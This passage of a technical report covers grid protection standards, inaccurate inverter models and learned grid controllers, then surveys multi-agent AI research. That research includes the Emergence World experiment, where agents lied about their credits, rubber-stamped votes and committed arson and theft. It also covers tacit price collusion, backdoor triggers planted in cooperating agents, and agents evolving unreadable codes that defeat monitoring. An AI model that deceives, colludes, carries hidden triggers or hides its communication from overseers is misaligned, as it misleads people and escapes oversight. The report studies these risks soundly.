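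The standard has two weak points. First, each planning coordinator evaluates the schemes in its own area, so it needs good information about schemes in neighbouring areas. The 2011 blackout crossed several organisations' boundaries. Second, the standard exempts "limited impact" schemes from certain tests. A scheme qualifies if it could not contribute to a cascade or similar collapse, either by failing or by operating unnecessarily. The S Line RAS, which protected one transformer, might have seemed to qualify until somebody simulated it together with the separation scheme at San Onofre.

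NERC is revising PRC-012 as part of a project on operational studies for inverter-based plants. Voting on the project's drafts ran until May 4, 2026, according to *NERC Standards Development Update for FERC Order 901* (2026) by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. In August, Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, still listed the project as under development.

PRC-027-1, a standard in force since April 1, 2021, covers the coordination of protection settings to make relays operate in the intended order during a short circuit. Many relays act faster when the current is larger, so a change in short-circuit current can upset that order. The standard requires periodic checks, and ReliabilityFirst (2021) identifies gradual changes in this current as the risk behind the requirement.

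Owners can meet that requirement by repeating the full coordination study within six calendar years. They can instead compare fault currents with a baseline over the same period and repeat the study only where the current has changed by 15% or more, according to TRC's *NERC Protection System Compliance Studies Due This Year*, a consultancy's guide. If the baseline is 10,000 amps, a new study is due once the fault current falls to 8,500 amps or rises to 11,500. The baseline may be a weak starting point, because when FERC approved the standard in 2018, it dropped its proposal that owners first show that their relays were properly coordinated.

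PRC-027 also covers only the clearing of faults. While drafting it, NERC left overloads, voltage and frequency to other standards. Even a perfect PRC-027 study would therefore not have compared the overload relays at Coachella Valley with the separation scheme on Path 44. Neither PRC-012 nor PRC-027 covers the dip counters in Virginia's data centres.

### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

A study can satisfy every rule and still give the wrong answer if its models are wrong. In May 2021, solar plants around Odessa in West Texas lost 1,112 MW of output after a fault on the grid. ERCOT (2022) reported that another fault in June 2022 reduced solar output at 14 sites by 1,709 MW, not counting generation that recovered within a second. Nine of those sites had also lost output in 2021. In each event, inverters from a single manufacturer accounted for more than 60% of the loss, which suggests a common-mode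 response.

Inaccurate models were a key finding of NERC's report on the 2022 event and of earlier reports, according to *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, a commentary from ESIG, an association of power engineers. The problem extended well beyond Texas. NERC's May 2025 alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, reports more than 15,000 MW of unexpected losses in major events since 2016. Planning studies had predicted none of these events, and NERC could not reproduce the plants' behaviour in simulations even after it knew what had happened.

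A survey that NERC published a month before the alert suggests one reason. NERC (2025) collected data on 150 inverter-based plants and compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in two sets of model files, one from the owners and one from the regional grid models that planners share. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the settings matched.

| Setting | Field matches owner's model file | Field matches whole-grid model |
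|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency below which the plant responds | 42% | 35% |
| Frequency above which the plant responds | 40% | 33% |
| Voltage that starts low-voltage ride-through | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage that starts high-voltage ride-through | 52% | 37% |

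Planners usually knew whether a plant would respond to a change in frequency, but seldom had the right figures for how or when. Wrong figures can hide a large loss of generation. In a hypothetical example, the models of ten 200 MW plants stay connected until the voltage falls to 80% of normal, but the real inverters trip at 85%. A simulated fault that lowers the voltage to 82% would show no loss, while the same fault on the grid would disconnect all 2,000 MW.

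The survey probably overstates the errors in the models somewhat. Owners also typed their model settings into a worksheet, and for the high-frequency threshold these entries matched their own files only 51% of the time, so some of the mismatches in the table may be clerical errors in the survey. A match rate also does not measure the size of the differences. However, NERC relied on owners' accounts of their field settings and did not inspect the plants, so some apparent matches may also be wrong.

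Many owners did not have the information readily available, although NERC had asked for basic facts, such as protection settings, that it expected them to keep. Some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to complete the worksheet, and NERC had to extend the deadline by two months. Secrecy about control software is therefore only part of the difficulty.

The survey also found that about two-thirds of the protection settings did not use the full capability of the inverters. Some safety margin is reasonable, but a plant with an unnecessarily tight setting disconnects when its equipment could have kept running. Better models would let planners predict these disconnections, but preventing them would require changing the settings.

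In its May 2025 alert, NERC asked planners to require evidence that models match measured equipment behaviour, and to check plants already in operation. It also asked them to publish their performance tests so that developers could do more design work before applying for a connection. Owners had to report their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. Some of this work has since become compulsory. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), issued in February, approved new standards for the data that planners collect and for checking system models against real events.

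### Changes after the study and events outside it

The alert warned that a firmware update can reset a plant's controls to the factory defaults. It asked owners to track every update, check that the equipment still matches its model, and tell planners about any change. Without such notice, planners would keep using a model that was accurate before the change but no longer matches the plant.

Periodic reviews catch slower changes only if the reviews are frequent enough. At Beck, growing demand made the relays' new setting unsafe in less than three years. A review every five or six years could easily have missed that change.

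The list of contingencies is a separate weakness, since even with a perfect model, a study covers only the contingencies that engineers simulate. A grid with a total of 1,000 lines and generators has 499,500 possible pairs of losses, which would take almost a year to simulate at one minute each, and about 166 million sets of three. Engineers therefore simulate only a selection, and they tend to pick events that resemble past problems.

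Timing further increases the number of cases planners need to simulate. In Virginia in 2024, the data centres stayed disconnected only because the voltage dipped three times within a minute. Even with an exact model of every building, a planner who simulated a single fault on the same line could have found that the demand came back. To predict the lasting disconnection, the planner would have had to include the repeated attempts to restore the line, with the right delays between them.

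The record of blackouts cannot show how often interaction studies work, because it leaves out the disturbances that engineers prevented by changing settings after a simulation. But the losses since 2016 do show that a clean study result means little unless somebody has checked the models against the equipment.

### What investigators can add

Investigators know which contingency occurred, but they need good high-speed recordings to see how each device responded. A control room that takes a reading every four seconds has less than a 2% chance of catching a 66-millisecond voltage dip, the longest in the Virginia event. High-speed recorders sample the voltage wave many times in each cycle.

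In recordings from Odessa in 2022, measured frequency in far West Texas briefly dropped to 58.83 hertz and rose as high as 60.26, extremes that slower instruments would miss. Some instruments in the south of the state showed dips to just below 59.7. A fault can abruptly shift the timing of the voltage wave, and an instrument that calculates frequency over a very short interval then gives a misleading figure, so the extreme local readings did not mean that the whole grid had slowed down that much. ERCOT concluded that plants should not base protection settings on such momentary values.

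An investigation can also warn owners of similar equipment. After battery plants lost output in two events in March and April 2022, NERC noted that most of their inverters came from companies that also made solar inverters. It advised treating batteries as a possible source of the same problems, although these were the first major events to involve battery plants.

But a good investigation prevents repeat failures only if somebody acts on its findings. Eight of the sites that lost output near Odessa in 2022 had appeared in NERC's report on the 2021 event. By 2025 NERC had published ten major event reports and found that plant owners were not following its voluntary recommendations.

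FERC ordered NERC in October 2023 to write enforceable standards for inverter-based plants. Three of these, PRC-028, PRC-029 and PRC-030, had been approved by July 2025, according to Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*. PRC-028 requires plants to have equipment that records disturbances. PRC-030 requires owners to analyse unexpected losses of output and correct the causes. PRC-029 requires plants to ride through specified disturbances, and FERC (2025) approved it to reduce the tripping seen in earlier events. The rule it replaced for these plants covered protection settings, so a plant could comply and still disconnect for another reason.

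Engineers can use the new recordings to correct their models. They simulate the recorded fault, compare the results with what each plant did, and adjust the model until the two agree. Matching one event is limited evidence that a model is accurate, because a different fault may activate controls that the first did not. A model may also match only part of an event. The model of the 2011 blackout matched what happened only until San Diego separated from the grid.

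## What changes when grid controllers learn?

Engineers studying a grid assume that a device will keep behaving like its model until someone changes its settings or software. This assumption is harder to rely on with a learned controller, whose behavior can change whenever its owner retrains it. So far, utilities mostly use learned systems to forecast and advise, and there are few clear examples of one operating grid equipment by itself.

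### What AI does on grids today

Forecasting is the best-documented use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that predict how much energy Texas's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. They forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead by averaging the results of seven machine-learning models. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, some of which its existing checks could miss for more than six months. It lists advising operators in an emergency only as a possible future use, along with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error.

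AI also helps with planning. PJM and Duke Energy use it to speed up parts of the process for connecting new plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same purpose.

People still make the decisions in grid control rooms. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the grid operators RTE and TenneT, describes engineers who look for solutions by hand, check them in a simulator and have few automated assistants. The assistant discussed in the paper would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines and would learn from operators' feedback. Its advice would have to arrive before what the paper calls the "Last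 Time To Decide". If a line will trip in ten minutes and the remedy takes four to carry out, the operator has six minutes to choose. The US Energy Department is now funding tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

Some products come closer to direct control. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from 2026, describes software from Emerald AI that turns a utility's request for lower demand into targets for a data centre's computing, cooling and batteries. The utility decides when to make a request, and both sides agree the limits in advance. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones. In protection, *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System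 Protection*, a report by the PES PSRC committee of relay engineers, includes a real-life application and lists using neural networks to detect some hard-to-find faults as an emerging use.

Nobody seems to have a full count of the AI systems that utilities use. New York's utility regulator ordered an inventory in September 2026 because the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear", Utility Dive reports. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) cites an expert who said few utilities would be able to trace afterwards what an AI system did, what information it used or why it acted. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid. That is plausible if managing includes forecasting, but the examples above do not show that learned systems have taken over direct control.

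A model that only advises operators can still affect a lot of power. Santee Cooper's finance chief said that a one-degree error in a temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 MW. If many utilities bought the same forecasting model, they could all be short of power in the same hour. This would be a common-mode response, carried out by human operators acting on the model's forecasts.

### The L2RPN contests and what followed

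Research on direct control is much further along than its use. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, created the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests, in which software had to keep a simulated grid running through emergencies. The Chinese company Baidu won the 2020 round, which had about 300 contestants. According to E&E News, the organisers called Baidu's program "superhuman" because it could handle five grid tasks at once, while the most capable people manage three. The organisers also found that learned systems eventually failed in some emergencies that people could probably have solved, and recommended pairing the software with human controllers. Jeremy Renshaw of the research institute EPRI expected widespread adoption to take five to fifteen years.

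The shorter of those periods has now passed. The contests continued until at least 2023, and researchers are still working on the same task, which is largely to reroute power by switching connections within the grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) says real-world deployment of reinforcement-learning controllers "remains limited" and names safety as a fundamental barrier. Standard training maximises the average reward, so a controller can score well and still do something catastrophic in a rare disturbance. Mussi and colleagues add that reinforcement learning struggles on large networks.

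The safety-shielding paper proposes letting a learned policy choose the strategy while a fixed set of checks blocks unsafe actions before they reach the grid. This should prevent many errors by a single controller. It is less certain to prevent an interaction failure, because a check on one controller's action depends on assumptions about what the others will do next.

### Behaviour that no settings sheet describes

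An engineer can work out when a relay will trip from the threshold and delay on its settings sheet. There is no such sheet for a neural network, because its response depends on many internal weights, none of which corresponds to a rule like "disconnect at 50.2 hertz". The simulated controller in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) receives, among other things, the loading of 59 lines. Even if an engineer sorted each reading into only low, medium and high, there would be 3⁵⁹, or about 10²⁸, combinations to test.

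ERCOT says adoption is slow partly because it is difficult to explain what models do, and hopes that newer techniques will help. One technique estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. Another finds the smallest change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Both can help an operator judge a particular recommendation, but neither establishes what the controller would do in an untested situation.

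In one respect, a learned controller could be easier to study than today's inverters. NERC's survey found that planners' models often contained the wrong settings. If an owner shares a trained network's file, planners can run the controller itself in a simulation with the other devices. This helps only if the file matches the version in service and the simulation includes the right situations.

### Outside the training data

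A fixed rule can be wrong for a new situation, but an engineer can predict what it will do. A neural network may respond unpredictably and without warning to conditions unlike its training data. Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Organising AI for safety*, point out that neural networks often fail to detect when a state is beyond their capabilities. The networks also cannot reliably distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy data from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar case. An operator therefore cannot tell from the output alone when a controller needs retraining.

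A cascade soon takes a grid into conditions that are unfamiliar to a learned controller. Operators correct most disturbances early, so records of normal operation contain few examples of a grid collapsing. Simulation can supply more examples, but they are only as accurate as its models. If many sites use copies of one trained network, they share the same gaps in its training, much as the data centres in Virginia shared their reference designs.

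When grid conditions change after training, one response is to give the controller better information. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy on a simulated grid with 10 adjustable generators, 12 renewable-like ones and battery storage, then freezes it and makes demand more uncertain than in training. The experiment tests whether a better running estimate of demand can limit the loss of performance. Another response is to retrain the controller on the new conditions, but this causes a different problem when several controllers share a grid.

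### When two controllers retrain

Suppose a grid is short of 100 MW at the same hour every day, and two companies each own a controller that can supply up to 100 MW. Each company trained its controller in a simulation where nothing else responded to the shortage, so each controller learned to supply the full 100 MW. On their first day together, they supply 200 MW and turn the shortage into a 100 MW surplus.

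Both companies then retrain on that day's data. In each controller's data, something else supplied the full 100 MW, so its best response is to supply nothing. The next day neither supplies anything and the whole shortage remains. After another round of retraining, both supply 100 MW again, and the cycle repeats without end. The table compares this with two other ways of retraining.

| Day | Both retrain fully (MW) | Both move half way (MW) | They retrain one at a time (MW) |
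|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| 3 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

If each controller moves only halfway to its new best response, both go from 100 MW to 50 MW. The total then matches the need, and neither can do better by changing. If they retrain one at a time, the first drops to 0 and the second stays at 100 MW because all of it is still needed. The need is met, but one company now meets all of it.

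Each controller learns the best response to its data, but those data record the other controller's past behavior, and the other controller is changing too. Engineers call such an environment non-stationary. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, explains that every agent in a group of learners faces this problem, because the others' actions are part of its environment.

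Moving half way is not safe for every group. Suppose N identical controllers each supply x. The best response for any one of them is 100 − (N − 1)x. If each moves a fraction a of the way there, its new supply is x + a(100 − Nx), and the gap between need and total supply is multiplied by

1 − aN

The three voltage controllers that were unstable together followed the same formula, with a correction of 0.8 in place of a. When a is one half, two controllers give a factor of 0, so the gap closes in one step. Four give a factor of −1, so the gap reverses at each step but stays the same size. For example, if four controllers each supply 30 MW against a target of 100 MW, the total is 120 MW. Each moves halfway towards 10 MW and so supplies 20 MW. The total falls to 80 MW, so each then moves halfway towards 40 MW and returns to 30 MW. With five controllers, the swings grow until the controllers reach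 their limits.

Keeping old data also helps. If the two original controllers train on every day so far, each responds to the other's average supply. That average is 100 after the first day, so both supply nothing on the second. After two days the average is 50, so both supply 50 from then on. But a controller with a long memory adapts slowly. After 100 days, a new day makes up only 1% of its data, even if a power station has just closed.

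The example leaves out the measurements that real controllers make as they act. A controller that measured the grid's frequency could reduce its output within seconds of detecting a surplus. The danger is greater for decisions made in advance, such as how much reserve to schedule for the evening.

Retraining also limits how long a test result stays valid. A joint simulation of the two controllers on the third day would be weak evidence of how they behave on the fourth. In *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, Chertkov (2026) calculates an upper limit on how far a given controller is from the best possible one. The limit was 2.8% for a simple controller on a simulated grid with 118 nodes. Such a limit applies only to the version simulated, so the controller's owner has to recalculate it after retraining. Some learned controllers do keep a stability guarantee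 through retraining, because the learning method restricts what they can learn.

Freezing the controllers would avoid the cycle, but they would then fall behind as the grid changes. Staggering the retraining would also work if somebody knew every owner's schedule. Staggering may be difficult, though, because the same event can prompt many owners to retrain at once. Gazos and colleagues note that an AI-based fault detector needs retraining each time someone adds or removes a power source. One new solar plant could therefore start several retrainings in the same week.

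### Learning to coordinate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several controllers train at the same time, usually in a simulation, and can learn to coordinate. If the two companies had trained their controllers together and rewarded them for a combined supply of 100 MW, the controllers could have learned how to split the supply before the companies connected them to the grid.

When agents share a reward, it is harder to tell which of them earned it. If one agent supplies 100 MW and another supplies nothing, both receive the full reward, and the idle one may learn to do nothing. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the rerouting of power among several agents and adjusts the reward to make each agent's contribution clearer.

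Darius and colleagues report an encouraging result for voltage control from a method called the Causal Inference Communication Model. Each agent sees only part of the grid and needs information from the others, but constant messages use scarce bandwidth. The agents therefore use a model of cause and effect to judge whether each message is worth sending. They communicated up to 30 to 40% less often, and voltage stability stayed the same or improved. So learned agents can coordinate with fewer messages without making the voltage less stable, at least when they share a goal. The figures do not show that learned agents control voltage better than conventional equipment.

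Agents with competing goals can also learn to coordinate in ways that disadvantage customers. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment by Paudel and Das in which simulated owners of electric-vehicle chargers used reinforcement learning to set prices. The results ranged from 0.14 to 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion (keeping prices high without an agreement). Darius and colleagues read this as clear evidence of moderate collusion.

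In a third experiment they describe, by Chen and colleagues, an attacker planted triggers in a group of cooperating agents that made agents choose the worst available action instead of the best. When no trigger was active, the group performed normally, so it could have passed a joint test despite having what amounts to a hidden failure.

### The Fraunhofer scenario

Darius and colleagues use these results to imagine a smart grid in which AI agents work at every level. Agents in homes buy and sell power. Others manage virtual power plants (groups of small generators, batteries and customers that operate as one), forecast demand, relieve overloaded lines and allocate reserves. At the top, agents trade across borders and help keep the frequency steady. The researchers identify four harmful patterns that could arise in this hypothetical grid without any single agent failing.

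The first is herding. A favourable forecast leads some trading agents to buy electricity, and the price rises slightly. Agents that follow trends respond by buying too. News services report the higher price, which triggers more purchases. Eventually the price bears little relation to supply and demand, and it collapses.

The second is tacit collusion, as in the charger experiment. One seller's algorithm tries a higher price, a competitor's algorithm learns that matching it is more profitable than undercutting it, and both keep raising their prices. A shared supplier of pricing software could have the same effect by giving competitors the same pricing rule.

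The third pattern mixes agents that follow trends, agents that bet against trends, and agents that send false signals to profit from the others. The paper predicts that prices will swing unpredictably between bubbles and crashes.

These three patterns concern markets, and they endanger the grid only when equipment responds to the price. For example, if 200,000 home batteries each start charging at 5 kilowatts when the price drops, they add 1,000 MW of demand at once. The batteries would all be following the same rule, like Germany's solar systems at 50.2 Hz.

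The fourth pattern is closer to protection and control. Agents that have to balance a grid together may develop their own code for exchanging information. The code can be very efficient, but people may not be able to read it, and it can keep changing as the agents learn. Software that detects intruders by looking for abnormal messages then has no stable baseline for comparison. An attacker or an unfamiliar fault could disrupt the code, and the agents would stop coordinating when coordination was most needed. In the paper's scenario, this leads to a large blackout.

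The early steps of that chain have some experimental support, but the last ones have much less. To show that failures spread through power and communication networks, Darius and colleagues cite a 2003 blackout in Italy and a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, but they don't link either event to learning agents. They also note that some trading agents may have safeguards that stop them from following a trend indefinitely. The scenario describes ways a future grid could fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

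### The microgrid study

A microgrid is a small local network that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own. Gazos and colleagues, a team of sociologists and computer scientists, studied proposals for running microgrids with AI that were published between 2015 and July 2022. Most of the technology was still at the research stage. Like the Fraunhofer scenario, the study describes possible weaknesses rather than observed failures.

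The team drew on theories of industrial accidents to choose five features to compare:

- how complex the interactions between components are
- how tightly the components are coupled, meaning how little time or slack there is between one step and the next
- whether control is central or local
- how quickly conditions and equipment change
- how well the controllers can adapt

They then examined three jobs that AI might do. Better forecasting gives the other controllers time to prepare, which loosens the coupling. But several functions depend on the same forecast, so one bad prediction can cause errors in all of them.

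In fault detection, a neural network can distinguish more kinds of fault than a conventional method can, but only those included in its training data. More complex models also take longer to respond, which is a serious drawback in a small power network with little inertia. One proposal is to balance a central AI system with simpler, faster local devices. That would restore the speed but add devices that can interact.

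Energy management, the third job, decides which sources run and which customers lose power first in a shortage. A central system monitors the whole network, but if it fails, everything stops. Local controllers avoid this single point of failure and respond faster, but they must stay synchronised over a communication link. A system that learns priorities from past data may keep protecting customers whose needs are no longer critical.

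The proposals that Gazos and colleagues reviewed added AI to one function at a time and did not examine what would happen if forecasting, fault detection and energy management all used it. Suppose an AI forecaster underestimates the evening's demand by an amount within its accepted error. The energy management system relies on the forecast and lets the battery run low. When demand rises, the voltage sags, and a fault detector whose training data included such sags only during short circuits disconnects a healthy line. Gazos and colleagues warn that dangerous states could build up through unforeseen feedback even if every module worked reliably throughout its life.

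The study also finds that AI could make a microgrid safer in some ways, since early warning and quick isolation of faults give the rest of the system more time to respond. Whether this benefit outweighs the added complexity depends on the design, and a review of proposals cannot measure that. Newer designs may have closed some of the gaps the team found in research up to 2022.

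## What has been observed when AI agents act together?

The Fraunhofer scenario and the microgrid study describe how learned controllers might fail together. Most of the more direct evidence about AI agents comes from experiments. The best-documented interaction failures among deployed programs involve much simpler software. Groups of AI agents caused real incidents in 2026, but mostly by breaking rules.

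### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

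They also list seven risk factors, which can lead to any of these failures:

- information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not
- network effects: a small change in one agent or connection alters how the whole group behaves
- selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with harmful habits
- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops
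- commitment and trust: agents cannot make promises that others believe, or they commit to threats
- emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has
- multi-agent security: a group gives attackers openings that a single agent would not

Network effects and destabilising dynamics most closely resemble what happens on grids. Hammond and colleagues cite blackouts as an example of a network effect, and warn that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. They also expect many agents to run on a few underlying models and so share weaknesses, which could make them all react in the same way at once, as Germany feared would happen on its grid at 50.2 Hz. Destabilising dynamics include the kind of feedback that made three working voltage controllers unstable together. Information asymmetry contributed to the event in Virginia, where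 the utility and the data centre operators did not know each other's settings.

Miscoordination is the most similar of the three kinds of failure to a grid interaction failure, because the owners of protection devices mostly share the aim of keeping the grid running. Collusion can also be an interaction failure if every program does what its owner specified and the result harms customers.

### Two driving conventions

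To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One learned the American convention of moving right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other an Indian convention of moving left. Another model described traffic scenes to them, and each chose what to do. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

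Each specialised model followed the convention it had learned, so this is a pure interaction failure. But the experimenters built the clash into the training, so the failure rate is not evidence of how often real conventions clash. A road test in either country would also have rejected the model trained for the other country. The danger is greater where no authority has chosen a convention, as when two companies' agents must decide which of them gives way. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve many such problems, except where agents must act in a split second or where exchanging messages would take too many resources.

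### Five towns in Emergence World

The driving models had to make one decision at a time, whereas *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran groups of agents continuously for 15 days to see how their behaviour developed. The researchers, at the company Emergence AI, built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and put ten agents in each of five copies of it. Each agent had a lasting memory, access to real news and weather, and a role such as explorer or community anchor.

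Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Each started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. Agents could also propose laws, which needed 70% approval. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model. In the fifth, two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five towns.

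| Town | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 12 |

The Claude agents committed no violence, theft or arson. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, a rate that Akkil and colleagues classify as rubber-stamping. They also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the town's ledger showed it still had some. Each message is counted separately, so one lie told to five agents counts five times. The count excludes 11 false statements that agents made in declared experiments on one another.

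The Gemini agents also all survived, but they kept committing crimes until the last day. They talked a great deal, often about elaborate shared stories that had no support in the town's records.

In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours, and the victim hit back. Thefts and threats followed, and every agent was dead within days. The GPT-5-mini agents seldom broke the rules, but they all died too. They must have run out of energy, because the only other way an agent could die was by a vote, and they cast none.

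The mixed town had more votes and proposals than any other, but its agents agreed much less often. Seven of the ten died.

### The same model in different company

Akkil and colleagues' most important finding for component testing is that some models behaved differently in the mixed town. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that used a forbidden tool.

| Model | With its own kind | In the mixed town |
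|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Their main example is Kade, a Claude agent with the role of risk researcher, which broke no rules in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each, and Kade responded by threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice.

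The story is suggestive, but it rests on few violations. Kade committed three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, one would expect about 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions. If violations occurred independently, Kade would have roughly a one-in-four chance of committing none, even if its behaviour had not changed.

The Grok agents' behavior changed much more, and they broke the rules less often in the mixed town. Testing Grok only among copies of itself would therefore have greatly overstated its violations in this group. But the agents' roles may explain part of the drop. The early fights in the Grok town involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, Grok ran only Blackbox, while Gemini ran the other two. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, so a model's average can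 depend heavily on which roles it has.

### How far to trust the Emergence World results

The researchers ran each town several times but reported one representative run. They say the broad pattern was the same each time, although the numbers varied. Without the other runs, nobody can tell whether a difference such as 5.3% against 4.2% is larger than the normal variation between runs. The mixed town also used only one assignment of models to roles, so the study cannot separate the effect of an agent's role from the effect of the other agents around it.

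The instructions encouraged some of the trouble. The agents' prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, though it also listed violence as a crime. The instructions for the conflict mediator role were to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". A company deploying agents for useful work would be unlikely to write such prompts.

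The models were also each developer's cheaper versions, chosen to limit the cost of long runs. Some measurements are rough. An AI classifier flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but a check against the records confirmed only 12. The paper gives Flora's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another. It also says that the Grok agents died within four days, but its daily log shows new violations in their town on day six.

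Most of the harm in Emergence World came from agents breaking explicit rules by punching, stealing or burning buildings, so it was not an interaction failure as defined for grids. The GPT-5-mini town comes closer to one. Its agents did little harm to one another, but an agent could earn credits only if others voted for it, so a group in which nobody voted could not sustain itself. But the town's constitution required every agent to take part in votes, so these agents did not meet their specification either.

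Akkil and colleagues conclude that certifying a model by itself is incomplete, and that testers should also try it in realistic mixtures of agents. Their results are a good reason to run such tests but are too uncertain to predict what they would find.

### How errors grow or shrink in a team

Other experiments have studied mistakes rather than misconduct. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they asked the model ten factual questions about each article. It answered about 96% correctly at first but under 60% after the eighth rewrite.

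If every rewrite did the same damage, each one preserved about 94% of the answers that were still correct, since 0.96 × 0.94⁸ is roughly 0.59. An editor checking a single rewrite might accept that loss. This is an interaction failure if the specification allowed each rewrite to lose 6%, because every rewrite then passed while the eight together lost about 39% of the correct answers. If the specification required every fact to survive, most of the rewrites were slightly faulty on their own.

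Agents that work in parallel can do better than one agent, provided their mistakes are independent. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. The team is wrong only when at least two agents are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the team's error rate is 2.8%, less than a third of a single agent's. But suppose the second and third agents each read the first one's answer and copy it half the time. If the first agent is wrong, each of the others is wrong 55% of the time, and the team's error rate rises to 8.2%. If they always copy, the rate is 10%, and agreement among the three is no better evidence than a single agent's answer.

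*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that teams of language-model agents filtered out independent errors well, but that errors often grew into a false consensus when agents kept reusing one another's text. Debate does not necessarily solve this. A study cited in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that pressure to agree could suppress a correct minority view.

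A larger experiment suggests that results depend on both the task and the way the team is organised. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares teams with single agents, using an error amplification factor:

A = team's error rate / single agent's error rate

A factor below 1 means working as a team reduces errors. *SPD-RAG* (2026) summarises the study, which covered 180 configurations across five ways of organising agents. On tasks that agents could divide into parallel parts, having one agent coordinate the others improved performance by 80.9%. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports that teams did 39 to 70% worse on tasks where each step depended on the last.

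In the study's most quoted figures, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures make more sense as values of a second factor the study defines, which measures the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. They probably do not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. No team can fail more than 100% of its tasks, so a factor of 17.2 by the formula above would require a single agent to fail fewer than 6% of them, which is unlikely on difficult tasks. Both readings support having a coordinator check the work.

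Cemri and colleagues studied why seven popular systems for running teams of agents fail, across more than 200 tasks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which summarises the results, teams often did little better than a single agent, and the researchers identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The first is poor specifications, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. The second is breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or an agent not passing on information. The third is poor checking, such as accepting a wrong result or stopping too early.

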